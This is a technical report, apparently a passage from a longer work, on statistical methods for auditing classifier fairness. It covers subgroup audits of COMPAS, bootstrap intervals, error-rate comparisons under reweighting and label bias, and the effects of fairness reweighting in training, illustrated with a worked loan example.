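The subgroup consists of people with little criminal history. Among them, COMPAS rated African-American defendants high risk three times as often as other defendants. Gitiaux and Rangwala suggest that a judge might discount the score for such defendants.

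The value of $\gamma$ for race, 0.024, is surprisingly large. Multiplied by four, it contributes about 9.5 points to the corrected gap, yet the raw gap was only 9 points. If the figure follows the definition, matching on age and criminal record explained almost none of the difference. COMPAS may depend only weakly on recorded criminal history, or the weights may have left the groups unbalanced.

### Other explanations for the COMPAS result

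The felony counts in the worst subgroup still differ by 0.12, but this probably matters little. Across the whole sample, a difference of 2 felonies goes with a difference of 9 points in high-risk ratings. Even if felonies caused all of that difference, 0.12 of a felony would account for only about half a point of the remaining 4 points, unless the first felony has a far larger effect than later ones.

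Age is a more serious concern. The summary of the worst subgroup gives no ages, so a reader can't tell whether its two groups differed in age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. By their estimate, each additional year of age lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 until about age 22, but by only 0.025 after 48. A small age difference among the youngest defendants could therefore produce a noticeable difference in scores. People with short records and high scores are quite likely to be young.

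COMPAS also uses information that the auditors lacked. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* lists five inputs to the violence score: history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as breaking the terms of probation), vocational and educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. The public data that Rudin and colleagues assembled contained none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education, and only 3 of the 5 on noncompliance. Gitiaux and Rangwala also matched on the degree of the current charge, which is not an input to the score.

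In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, COMPAS's maker, equivant, says that most of the 137 inputs critics often cite are not predictors. The exact formula is still unclear. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* raises the possibility that proprietary functions transform the two ages before they enter the formula.

A single missing yes-or-no input could explain a ratio of 3 only if it were at least three times as common among the African-American defendants. Several missing inputs together could explain it more easily. If scores within the subgroup follow a bell curve, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the share above the cut-off from 2% to 6%. Moderate differences in employment, schooling and age at first arrest might add up to that shift. Whether employment and schooling *should* justify a higher score is a separate question,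 since discrimination may have shaped both.

Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. They removed the estimated effect of age from the violence score, then predicted the rest from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced their best model's typical error only from 0.450 to 0.439. This suggests that direct use of race is an unlikely explanation for the subgroup result. It doesn't contradict that result, because a disparity that affects a few people hardly changes a model's overall accuracy.

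The result is best read as a reason to investigate. COMPAS gave high scores more often to African-American defendants with short records, and the auditing features don't explain why. Even in that subgroup, 94% of defendants were not rated high risk. The conference version, *mdfa*, calls its notion of unequal treatment associational rather than causal. This audit also did not use the defendants' later conduct, so it provides no evidence that the higher scores were mistaken.

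### Classifiers before and after repair

Gitiaux and Rangwala also tested whether methods that equalise overall rates protect smaller subgroups. They trained a logistic classifier on each of three datasets, then applied two repairs from earlier research. Feldman and co-authors' method alters the features so they reveal less about group membership, and Agarwal and co-authors' method trains the classifier under a fairness constraint.

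The Adult classifier predicted whether someone earned less than \$50,000, and the auditors compared women with men. The German classifier predicted bad credit, and the auditors again compared by gender. The Crimes dataset covered 1,994 American communities instead of individuals. Its classifier predicted high rates of violent crime, and the auditors compared communities where at least 20% of residents were African-American with the rest. The table gives the ratio between the groups in the worst subgroup, with the ratio for the whole dataset in brackets.

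| Dataset | No repair | Altered features | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.88 (1.08) | 1.44 (0.99) | 1.60 (1.03) |
| German | 1.26 (1.07) | 1.10 (1.04) | 1.04 (1.01) |
| Crimes | 5.76 (1.00) | 5.74 (1.00) | 5.24 (1.00) |

On the Adult dataset, both repairs brought the overall ratio close to 1, so an audit of overall rates would have passed both repaired classifiers. Yet in the worst subgroup, they still labelled women as low earners 44% to 60% more often than men. According to the preprint, this subgroup consisted of highly educated people of about 50 who worked long hours.

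But some of that disparity may come from incomplete matching. In the worst subgroup for the unrepaired classifier, men worked 48.0 hours a week and women 44.8, a gap of 3.2 hours, or about half the 6-hour gap in the whole dataset. With the fairness constraint, a 2-hour gap remained.

The other two datasets are less informative. On the German data, the ratio under the fairness constraint is 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across splits, so it can't be distinguished from 1. Gitiaux and Rangwala nevertheless describe the subgroup ratios as significantly above 1 throughout. On Crimes, the overall ratio was already 1.00 before any repair, so it isn't surprising that the repairs did little for the worst subgroup.

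### Testing a subgroup on new data

A search for the worst subgroup will find an apparent disparity even if the model is fair. Suppose an auditor divides 800 applicants into 20 subgroups, each with 20 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the model refuses each applicant with a probability of 20%. The gap in refusal rates within a single subgroup has a standard error of almost 13 points. The largest gap against A will typically be about 24 points by chance.

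The remedy is to find the subgroup in one part of the data and measure the gap in another, as Gitiaux and Rangwala did. For an audit with KMM weights, the procedure could be:

1. Split each group at random into a search half and a test half.
2. In the search half, compute the weights, check them without looking at the decisions, and then search for the worst subgroup.
3. Write down a rule that determines who belongs to that subgroup.
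4. In the test half, select the people who fit the rule, compute new weights for them, and measure the corrected gap.

The test half needs new weights because the KMM weights from the search half don't carry over to it and might not balance the subgroup anyway.

Splitting the data 100 times and averaging, as in the COMPAS audit, makes the result depend less on any one split. But the splits reuse the same 7,000 people, so the standard deviation across them doesn't measure the uncertainty about defendants in general. The audit may also flag a somewhat different subgroup in each split, so an average description of these subgroups may not fit any of them.

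### A confidence interval for the corrected gap

The test half gives one estimate of the gap, and the bootstrap can put an interval around it. The auditor resamples each group separately, recomputes the target mix, the weights and the gap each time, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

For the full loan example, with no search, this gives the 8-point gap a standard error of about 6.3 points and an interval from roughly −4 to 20. With 200 applicants, the auditor can't rule out that the model treats the groups alike. At the same rates, the interval would exclude zero with about 480 applicants. If the auditor had used half of the 200 for a search, the margin would grow from 12 points on either side to about 17. An auditor who named the subgroup in advance doesn't need to split the data and should use all of it.

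Keeping the original weights in every resample gives a standard error of 6.6 points here, which is slightly too large because fixed weights don't correct for chance changes in A's mix of records. With many features and poor overlap, the weights can change a lot between resamples, and keeping them fixed would hide that instability. Subsampling is safer when many KMM weights are zero, for the reasons given in the previous section.

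### Auditing many subgroups at once

Auditors often want to report on a list of subgroups rather than only the worst one. Cherian and Candès (2023) developed bootstrap methods for this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They measure each subgroup's disparity as its average result minus a target, such as the overall average.

One method gives bounds that hold for every subgroup at once. In each resample, the auditor recalculates all the disparities, scales their deviations from the original estimates for subgroup size, and records the largest. A high percentile of these largest deviations sets the margin for every subgroup. Because the margin allows for the largest error across all the listed subgroups, the auditor can choose which ones to report after seeing the data.

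The guarantee holds exactly only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held in 84% of trials with 100 people and in about 90% with 1,600. An auditor with a few hundred applicants can therefore expect the bounds to fail a little more than 10% of the time.

The other method flags subgroups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, and limits the expected share of false flags, for instance to 10%. This is less strict than requiring every flag to be right, which suits an audit whose flags lead to further investigation. On census income data, with that 10% limit, the actual share of false flags was below 5% at every sample size. For cases with infinitely many possible subgroups, Cherian and Candès suggest finding candidates in one half of the data with a regression tree and testing them in the other half. The tree produces subgroups that the auditor can describe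 in words, such as "under 25 with no prior felonies".

They too audited COMPAS, but instead measured how often it rated people who did not go on to reoffend as high risk. Allowing for the number of subgroups, they flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 as at least 5 points above average. Among African-American defendants, the flags were concentrated on the young. Gitiaux and Rangwala's summary omits ages, which matters more given these results.

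Cherian and Candès recalculate an estimated target in every resample, and an auditor should do the same with estimated weights. Their proofs don't automatically cover KMM, because they require an estimated target to behave like an average in large samples, and weights stuck at zero may break that condition.

The bounds also extend to reweighted populations. With a Gaussian kernel, one calculation covers every smooth, non-negative weighting of the features up to a certain size. An auditor could use this to bound a group's refusal rate under many target mixes. However, the bounds treat each weighting as known, so they do not include the error from estimating it.

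### A later audit with similar weights

The closest later method is the Conditional Bias Scan, from *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023). It weights the comparison group by the odds of belonging to the protected group, estimated by logistic regression. It then fits a model to the weighted comparison group and uses that model to predict how the classifier would have treated each member of the protected group if group membership made no difference. The scan looks for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from these predictions.

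The scan defines each subgroup by a list of feature values, such as men with 0 to 5 prior offences, so the result is easy to read. It searches one feature at a time and finds the best set of values without trying them all. For a feature with four values, it scores at most 7 of the 15 possible sets. It then moves on to another feature, and repeats the search from many random starting points to avoid getting stuck on a poor answer.

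To allow for the search, Boxer and colleagues compare the winning subgroup's score with the best scores that would arise without bias. In the loan example, an auditor could do something similar by shuffling the group labels among applicants with the same credit record. About 11% of shuffles give A at least 8 of the 16 clean-record refusals. The difference among clean records could therefore easily be due to chance, even before allowing for the auditor having looked at marked records too.

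In Boxer and colleagues' simulations based on the COMPAS data, the scan located planted biases more accurately than two earlier subgroup auditors, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. The comparison didn't include Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from their own experiments.

They acknowledge that their scan is reliable only if its models for group membership and for the expected result both have the right form. If the model for the expected result is poor, the significance test may miss a real bias. Gitiaux and Rangwala avoid choosing a form for group membership, but their method depends on the kernel and the network. Using both kinds of weights on the same subgroup would be a sensible check, since the two are unlikely to fail in the same way.

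## Comparing error rates after reweighting

An audit of errors measures how often the model is wrong about people in each group, so it requires each person's outcome. In lending, a false alarm is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and a missed case is an approval of someone who defaults. Banks normally learn the outcome only for loans they grant, so they cannot count false alarms. Suppose the bank in the loan example lends to all 200 applicants as a trial and records the model's decisions without acting on them.

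| Group and record | Repaid | False alarms | Defaulted | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 36 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A, marked | 36 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| B, clean | 72 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B, marked | 12 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The model's refusals are the same as before. Its false-alarm rate is 25% in A (18 of the 72 who repaid) and 9.5% in B (8 of 84). Its missed-case rate is 28.6% in A and 37.5% in B. To weight A to B's mix of records, the auditor applies the weights of 2 and 1/3 to both the top and the bottom of each fraction:

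$$\text{false alarms: } \frac{6 \times 2 + 12 \times \frac13}{36 \times 2 + 36 \times \frac13} = \frac{16}{84} = 19.0\%, \qquad \text{missed cases: } \frac{2 \times 2 + 6 \times \frac13}{4 \times 2 + 24 \times \frac13} = \frac{6}{16} = 37.5\%.$$

The gap in missed cases disappears, so it came entirely from the difference in records. The gap in false alarms shrinks from 15.5 points to 9.5. The remaining gap comes from people with clean records who repaid. The model refused one in six of them in group A and one in eighteen in group B.

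### When features predict outcomes differently

In every group in the table, 10% of applicants with clean records and 40% of those with marked records default, so covariate shift holds. An auditor needs that assumption to compare errors, but not to compare refusals.

A simpler model that refuses everyone with a mark and nobody else shows why. Matching on credit record gives it a corrected gap of zero in refusals. With the default rates above, it is also wrong about 20% of each group after weighting. Now suppose that heavy policing produced many of A's marks, and only 12 of A's 60 marked applicants default instead of 24. The model is wrong about the other 48, so A's weighted errors come to $4 \times 2 + 48 \times \frac13 = 24$. The groups' error rates now differ by 4 points, although the model makes the same decision for applicants with the same record.

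In general, weighting on features $X$ is sure to remove a gap in any error rate if

$$\Pr(R, Y \mid X, S) = \Pr(R, Y \mid X),$$

where $R$ is the model's score or decision and $Y$ is the true outcome. People with the same features must have the same chance of each combination of decision and outcome, whichever group they are in.

### Labels that miss some cases

The audit's error rates can be wrong if the outcome records, or labels, are wrong. Suppose bank staff informally give some struggling borrowers in B more time, and half of B's 16 defaults are never recorded. If defaults go unrecorded equally often among borrowers the model approved and those it refused, 5 of the 8 hidden defaulters are people the model refused. The audit counts those 5 correct refusals as false alarms. B's false-alarm rate rises to 13 out of 92, or 14.1%, and the corrected gap falls from 9.5 points to 4.9.

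Bad labels can also create a gap. If staff give extra time only to the 6 defaulters in B whom the model approved, B's missed-case rate appears to be zero. The corrected gap is then 37.5 points, when the true gap is zero. The weights depend only on credit records, so they can't fix either mistake.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far hidden cases can move an error rate. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of a group that the model refused and the records list as repaying, $p_{00}$ the share that it approved and the records list as repaying, and $\alpha$ the share whose default is missing. The true false-alarm rate then satisfies

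$$\frac{p_{01}-\alpha}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{p_{01}}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}.$$

The rate is lowest if the model refused all the hidden defaulters and highest if it approved them all. When half of B's defaults are missing, the limits are 6.0% and 15.5%. A's weighted rate is 19.0%, so the corrected gap is between 3.6 and 13.1 points, and the model is harsher on A in every case. (If the group with hidden defaults were the weighted one, all the shares in the formula, including $\alpha$, would have to be weighted shares.)

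The problem is serious in criminal justice, where the label is usually a new arrest rather than a new offence. Fogliato and colleagues note that surveys suggest white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. They therefore calculated how many white reoffenders would need to have escaped arrest to overturn findings about two risk scores.

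COMPAS had seemed well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. It would fail a statistical test of calibration if as few as 20 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, provided they all had a score of 8. If their scores had to be more spread out, it would take 30. A second score, built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, had seemed badly calibrated, but it would pass if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest in the right pattern. These are the most favourable patterns for overturning each finding, so they show that the findings are fragile but not that they are wrong.

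An auditor needs better labels for at least some people. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a way to detect label errors concentrated in one group without using verified labels, but it presents the results as indicators rather than estimates of the true error rate. In the loan example, the auditor could check the full payment history of a random sample of borrowers from each group.

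### Four ways in which groups can differ

Even with perfect labels, equal error rates are a poor test of a model. If the auditor knows only credit records, the most accurate prediction is that everyone will repay, because fewer than half of the applicants with either kind of record default. That prediction is wrong for about 28% of A and 16% of B, because A has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies between 61% and 92% across groups of patients, and notes that some of this variation may reflect how common the condition was, which ranged from 8% to 61%.

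Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain when to expect such gaps. In some problems the features help cause the outcome, as debts help cause default, while in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Group membership is associated with unrecorded factors that affect the features or the outcome, but it isn't itself a cause in these graphs.

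| Setting | Direction | Differs between groups | Same in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features cause outcome | Mix of features | Outcome rate at given features |
| Outcome shift | Features cause outcome | Outcome rate at given features | Mix of features |
| Label shift | Outcome causes features | Outcome rate | Features of people with a given outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes features | Features of people with a given outcome | Outcome rate |

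Label shift means that a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different, as an inflamed patch does on darker skin. A complex shift combines these differences in prevalence and appearance, which belong to the same direction.

In each of these settings, even the best possible model does not generally perform equally well in both groups. A model is the best possible one here if its score equals the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. In some of the settings, a control variable explains the performance gap, meaning that the gap vanishes once the auditor gives both groups the same distribution of that variable. The possible control variables are the features $X$, the outcome $Y$ and the model's risk score $R$.

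| Setting | Blind model, however poor | Best possible blind model | Best possible model that receives the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $X$ | $X$ or $R$ | $X$ or $R$ |
| Label shift | $Y$ | $Y$ | $R$ |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | None | None | $R$ |

Under label shift, defaulters in A have the same features as defaulters in B, so a blind model gives them the same scores. False-alarm and missed-case rates are then equal without weighting, and only measures that mix the two outcomes, such as accuracy, need correcting. For the best model that receives the group, the score explains the gap because a score of 30% means a 30% risk in both groups. If a model receives the group but is not the best possible, none of the three variables is guaranteed to explain the gap.

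### Comparing a group with the reweighted population

To test a control variable $V$, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population to resemble one group. In this report's notation, the weights and the test statistic for group A are

$$w(v) \propto \Pr(S = A \mid V = v), \qquad T_A = \mathbb{E}[m(R,Y) \mid S = A] - M_A,$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance and $M_A$ is its weighted average over everyone, including A. If $V$ explains the gap, $T_A$ should be zero apart from chance.

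In the loan example, 40 of the 120 clean records and 60 of the 80 marked ones belong to A, so the weights are 1/3 and 3/4. The population's weighted false-alarm rate is

$$\frac{10 \times \frac13 + 16 \times \frac34}{108 \times \frac13 + 48 \times \frac34} = 21.3\%,$$

and $T_A$ is $25 - 21.3 = 3.7$ points. For missed cases it is zero. Weighting B alone to A's mix would give a false-alarm gap of 5.6 points. $T_A$ is smaller because A's own applicants are part of the population that A is compared with.

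These weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1, and no single person can dominate the result the way a rare applicant can with ordinary importance weights. But $T_A$ shrinks towards zero if A makes up most of the population, or if A's features nearly identify its members, because the test then mostly compares A with itself. Alongside $T_A$, an auditor should report the group sizes and how much the groups' features overlap.

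The simulations used one feature and two groups, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results generally agreed with the theory. For blind models, controlling for $X$ removed the difference in log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) only under covariate shift or when the feature nearly identified the group. Controlling for $Y$ removed it only under label shift. The confidence intervals treated the weights as fixed, which matters little with one feature.

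Another simulation used biased samples. In one version, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and a 25% chance in the other, while everyone else had an 80% chance. A model can fit such data perfectly and still misestimate risk in the full population, by different amounts for each group. Controlling for $X$, $Y$ or $R$ within the sample doesn't reveal these errors.

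Pfohl and colleagues then tried the method on Californian census records, with six racial and ethnic groups. They predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 and whether a low-income person under about 65 had public health insurance. Features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding each person's group as an input improved the income predictions only a little, but improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. Both results suggest that the relationship between the features and the outcome varies less across groups for income than for insurance.

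The income result may also be due to the inclusion of place of birth as a feature, since it partly reveals race and ethnicity, and features that reveal the group push the statistic towards zero. The causal graph behind the census data is unknown, so these tests can provide evidence against covariate shift but can't establish it.

### How a poor model can pass

For a blind model that uses only $X$, controlling for $X$ tests whether the features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups. The result depends on the data, not on the quality of the model. Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, an arbitrarily poor blind model passes this test, as does the best possible one.

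Suppose the bank trained its model mostly on people like B's applicants, few of whom have marks. The model is wrong about 10% of clean-record applicants and half of the marked ones, in both groups:

| Model | A's errors | B's errors | A's errors, weighted to B's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor on marked records (50% wrong) | 34% | 18% | 18% |
| Better on marked records (20% wrong) | 16% | 12% | 12% |

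The corrected gap is zero for both models. But if the bank could have built the better model, the poor one makes 18 avoidable errors about A's 100 applicants and only 6 about B's. The extra errors arise because the bank learned so little about credit records like A's. Weighting A to B's mix instead attributes them to the records themselves.

Controlling for the risk score has a similar weakness, because a score can be right on average at every score level in both groups and still omit information that would have separated group A's good risks from its bad ones.

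Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors read controlled results together with ordinary results for each group, and choose the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose. In the example, the ordinary figures of 34% and 18% would show that A fares badly, but not whether a better model was possible. Pfohl and colleagues leave the problem of separating avoidable from unavoidable error to future work. An auditor who has outcomes can start by training a model on A's records alone and testing it on other people from A. If it makes far fewer errors than the bank's model, the corrected gap of zero doesn't justify the bank's error rate for A.

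The same caution applies to audits of chest X-ray models. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested a model that labels some X-rays "no finding", so a false positive is a patient with a recorded finding whom the model clears. On one dataset, the false-positive rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for white and Asian patients. After they resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease prevalence, the rate was 20% for all three groups.

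A rate measured only among patients with findings doesn't depend on how many such patients there are, so age probably accounts for much of the change. The Black patients were 5 to 8 years younger on average, and the model tended to give younger patients higher "no finding" scores. But 23% is still the rate the Black patients in the original data would have experienced. If the model could do better on young patients, the balanced figures would not show it.

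Resampling did not remove every gap. For fluid around the lungs, the model detected 71% of cases in Black patients before resampling and 72% after. After resampling, it detected 78% of cases in white patients and 80% in Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues also caution that resampling cannot correct wrong labels. Experts would have to re-examine the images to do that.

Companies already use this kind of adjustment on their own products. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) compares error rates between patient groups before and after adjusting for the medical guideline applied to each case. If the system made more errors on guidelines that mostly concern one group, only the unadjusted comparison would show the resulting gap.

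### Comparing errors where the groups overlap

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a performance gap into three parts. They designed the method for a model that does worse on new data than on its training data, but it also works for comparing two groups. It reweights both groups to the shared target described in the section on overlap.

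With groups of equal size, each person's weight is the probability that someone with their features belongs to the other group. An auditor can estimate this probability with a classifier. In the loan example, clean records get a weight of 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B, and marked records get 1/4 in A and 3/4 in B. After weighting, 64% of each group's records are clean.

Counting false alarms and missed cases together, the model in the opening table is wrong about 20% of A's clean-record applicants, 10% of B's, and 30% of marked applicants in both groups. Its overall error rate is 26% for A and 14% for B. The 12-point gap splits as follows:

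| Step | Error rate | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|
| B with its own mix, moved to the shared mix | 14.0% to 17.2% | 3.2 points |
| From B to A, both with the shared mix | 17.2% to 23.6% | 6.4 points |
| A with the shared mix, moved to its own | 23.6% to 26.0% | 2.4 points |

Cai and colleagues attribute the middle part to a change in how features relate to outcomes. That is correct for their problem, where one model predicts from $X$ alone. In an audit, the middle part can also come from unequal treatment. Here it comes entirely from the model refusing creditworthy A applicants with clean records, because default rates for each kind of record are the same in both groups. The auditor has to compare those default rates before deciding which explanation applies.

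A large middle term can also indicate a missing feature. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia data to predict employment without using education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated, and their method attributed a substantial part of the drop to the middle term. When education was included, a model trained in West Virginia reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

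The shared target can be defined in other ways, such as by using the smaller of the two groups' shares at each feature value, which changes the middle part of the loan example from 6.4 points to 6.7. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on this choice. The two outer parts also belong in the audit report, because errors about people with no counterparts, such as the moneylender's ten customers, appear only there.

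## When the model itself is trained on rebalanced data

A developer can also put the weights into training. That changes the model itself, so the new model needs an audit of its own.

Suppose the bank trains a new model to imitate the 200 decisions in the loan example. The new model is blind and uses only the credit record. Its score is the predicted chance of refusal. Without weights, it learns the overall refusal rates: 16 of 120 for clean records, or 13.3%, and 40 of 80 for marked ones, or 50%. If the bank gives A's applicants the weights of 2 and 1/3 during training, the score for clean records becomes

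$$\frac{8 \times 2 + 8}{40 \times 2 + 80} = \frac{24}{160} = 15\%,$$

because A's clean-record applicants, whom the old model refused more often, now count as much as B's. The score for marked records stays at 50%.

The new model will score the real applicants, of whom 40% in A and 80% in B have clean records. The two groups' average scores differ by 14.7 points without training weights and by 14 points with them. This small improvement comes from higher scores for everyone with a clean record, which raise B's average (from 20.7% to 22%) more than A's (from 35.3% to 36%).

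If the bank turns the scores into decisions with a cut-off of 40%, the weights don't change any decisions. With either version, the bank refuses everyone with a mark and nobody else, so the raw gap is 40 points.

### Which sample to audit on

If the bank tests the new model on the rebalanced sample instead, both groups have an average score of 22% and the gap is zero. But the version trained without weights also has a gap of zero on that sample, as does any blind model that uses only the matched features. If a bank trains such a model on rebalanced data and reports the gap on the same data, the gap will therefore be zero regardless of how the model was trained.

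An auditor should test the model on data that represent the people it will be used on, and report any corrected gap beside that result. Here the uncorrected gap is 14 points, which is the difference applicants will experience. The corrected gap is zero, which shows that the difference comes entirely from their credit records.

The gap in average scores among real applicants depends on who they are. In the first section's example of a bank with several branches, 70% of A's applicants across the whole bank had clean records, so the gap would be only $0.1 \times 35 = 3.5$ points.

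### Weights that balance groups against labels

Many developers who reweight training data use a method with a different aim. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each person with sensitive attribute $s$ and training label $c$ the weight

$$W(s,c) = \frac{\Pr(S=s)\,\Pr(Y=c)}{\Pr(S=s,\,Y=c)}.$$

Reweighing gives each combination of group and label a weight equal to how common it would be if group and label were independent, divided by how common it actually is. The method doesn't use the other features, so it doesn't try to compare people with the same credit record.

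In the loan example the label is refusal, which 28% of all applicants received. Refused applicants get a weight of 0.74 in A and 1.56 in B, and approved applicants get 1.16 in A and 0.88 in B. Each group then has a weighted refusal rate of 28%. Training the same blind model with each kind of weight gives:

| Training weights | Score, clean | Score, marked | A's average | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
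| None | 13.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 14.7 points |
| Balance credit records | 15.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 14.0 points |
| Make group and label independent | 15.4% | 46.3% | 34.0% | 21.6% | 12.4 points |

After reweighing, the labels have no gap between groups, but the predictions of the model trained on them still have one. This is because the model doesn't take group membership as an input, marked records are still associated with refusal, and group A still has more marked records.

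Allowing the model to use group membership would cut the gap to 2.8 points. But the model would then score marked applicants at 39% in A and 64% in B, although the bank had refused half of the marked applicants in each group. An auditor who matched applicants on credit record would find a corrected gap of 7 points against B. Weights that equalise raw rates can therefore produce a model that fails an audit of how it treats similar people.

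Kamiran and Calders wanted a model that uses the sensitive attribute during training but not when it makes predictions. Deleting the attribute often did little to reduce the gap between groups. On the Adult income records, a decision tree's gap between men and women was 16.5 points with sex as an input and 16.7 without it. Reweighing reduced such gaps and kept accuracy high, though it did not perform as well as a method that changes some training labels. They altered only the training data and tested the models on unmodified data.

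### More missed cases in a small group

Ionescu and colleagues used simulations to find out who is worse off under these weights. They generated data for 10,000 people at a time from a known formula, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They varied whether group A made up a fifth or half of the population, and whether the event to be predicted, such as an illness, was less common, equally common or more common in A than in B. They repeated this 3,000 times, with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights.

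The most worrying case was a minority in which the event was more common than in the majority (13.5% against 10%). With logistic regression, the weights raised the minority's missed-case rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

The gap in missed-case rates between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that narrowing came from the minority's rate getting worse. A developer who looked only at the gap would have seen a success. When the group with more cases was the majority, only 15% of the narrowing came from the majority's rate getting worse, and most came from an 11.2-point fall in the minority's rate.

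Ionescu and colleagues tried six classifiers, including a random forest and a neural network. Weighting raised the higher-prevalence minority's missed-case rate in all six, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before weighting and a gap of 4.3 points against the minority afterward.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case. With the logistic regression, for example, the share of the minority flagged fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, or about 154 fewer people per 10,000. Of these, 82 were real cases and about 72 were false alarms. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the added missed cases and the avoided false alarms nearly cancel. For a serious disease, though, a missed case may be much worse than a false alarm.

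### Where the shift comes from

The size of the effect follows from the formula for the weights. Within group $g$, people with the event get the weight $\Pr(Y=1)/\Pr(Y=1 \mid g)$ and people without it get $\Pr(Y=0)/\Pr(Y=0 \mid g)$. At any given feature value, weighting therefore multiplies the odds of the event by the first weight divided by the second. The logarithm of that factor is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y=1 \mid g),$$

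where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds.

In the worrying case, the event's overall prevalence is $0.2 \times 13.5\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 10.7\%$. The shift for the minority is

$$\ln\frac{0.107}{0.893} - \ln\frac{0.135}{0.865} \approx -2.12 + 1.86 = -0.26,$$

which cuts its predicted odds by about 23%. A model that flags people above a 50% risk now flags members of this group only if their risk is above about 57%.

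The weights pull each group towards the overall prevalence, which a large group dominates. A majority group with the higher prevalence therefore moves little, and in the simulations its shift was −0.07.

The formula is exact in large samples for a correctly specified logistic regression that uses group membership and has no penalty on its coefficients. A blind model, which doesn't use group membership, can't shift a whole group, so the effect has to pass through features that differ between groups, as in the loan example. The simulations offer little guidance about blind models because the other features in them were independent of group membership.

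### When the labels undercount cases

The simulated labels were accurate, but if they had not been, the same shift could have been an improvement. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which mothers from ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to be screened or treated. Their recorded prevalence can then be lower than the majority's even if their true prevalence is higher, and the weights will raise their predicted risk.

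Suppose the minority's true prevalence is 13.5% but half of its cases are never recorded. The recorded prevalence is then 6.75% in the minority and 9.35% overall, and the weights raise the minority's log-odds by 0.35. The undercount had lowered them by 0.77, so the weights undo a little under half of the error. This partial correction is accidental, because the size of the shift depends on the majority's prevalence and not on how many cases are missing.

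A developer therefore needs evidence about the labels before choosing these weights. Ionescu and colleagues also recommend checking group sizes and prevalences first, and reporting each group's error rates before and after weighting. If the aim is equal missed-case rates, they suggest methods that target those rates directly, such as a separate cut-off for each group, but they did not test these methods.

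### Choosing weights for a stated goal

A developer can also search for weights instead of computing them from a formula. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates so far. Each candidate is a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for every combination of group and label, so the loan example would need four. The algorithm trains a model with each list and scores the model on predictive performance and fairness.

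On eleven public datasets, they compared these weights with Kamiran and Calders' and with no weighting. The searched weights could give better trade-offs, but the benefit depended strongly on the definition of fairness. They did best on the largest number of datasets when the goal was equal rates of favourable predictions, and the gains were less consistent when the goal was to limit differences in missed-case rates.

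Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, extended reweighing to models that predict amounts, such as how much to lend. They aim for separation, meaning that people with the same true outcome get similar predictions whichever group they belong to. They prefer separation to equal average predictions across groups because a perfect model can satisfy it even when outcomes differ between groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, their method reduces to Kamiran and Calders' reweighing.

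Xi and Yu prove that their weights guarantee separation in the training data, but only under an independence assumption. This guarantee may not hold for new people. In Ionescu and colleagues' results, the same weights left a gap of 2.1 points in missed-case rates with logistic regression and created a new gap with the decision tree.

### Why large neural networks can ignore the weights

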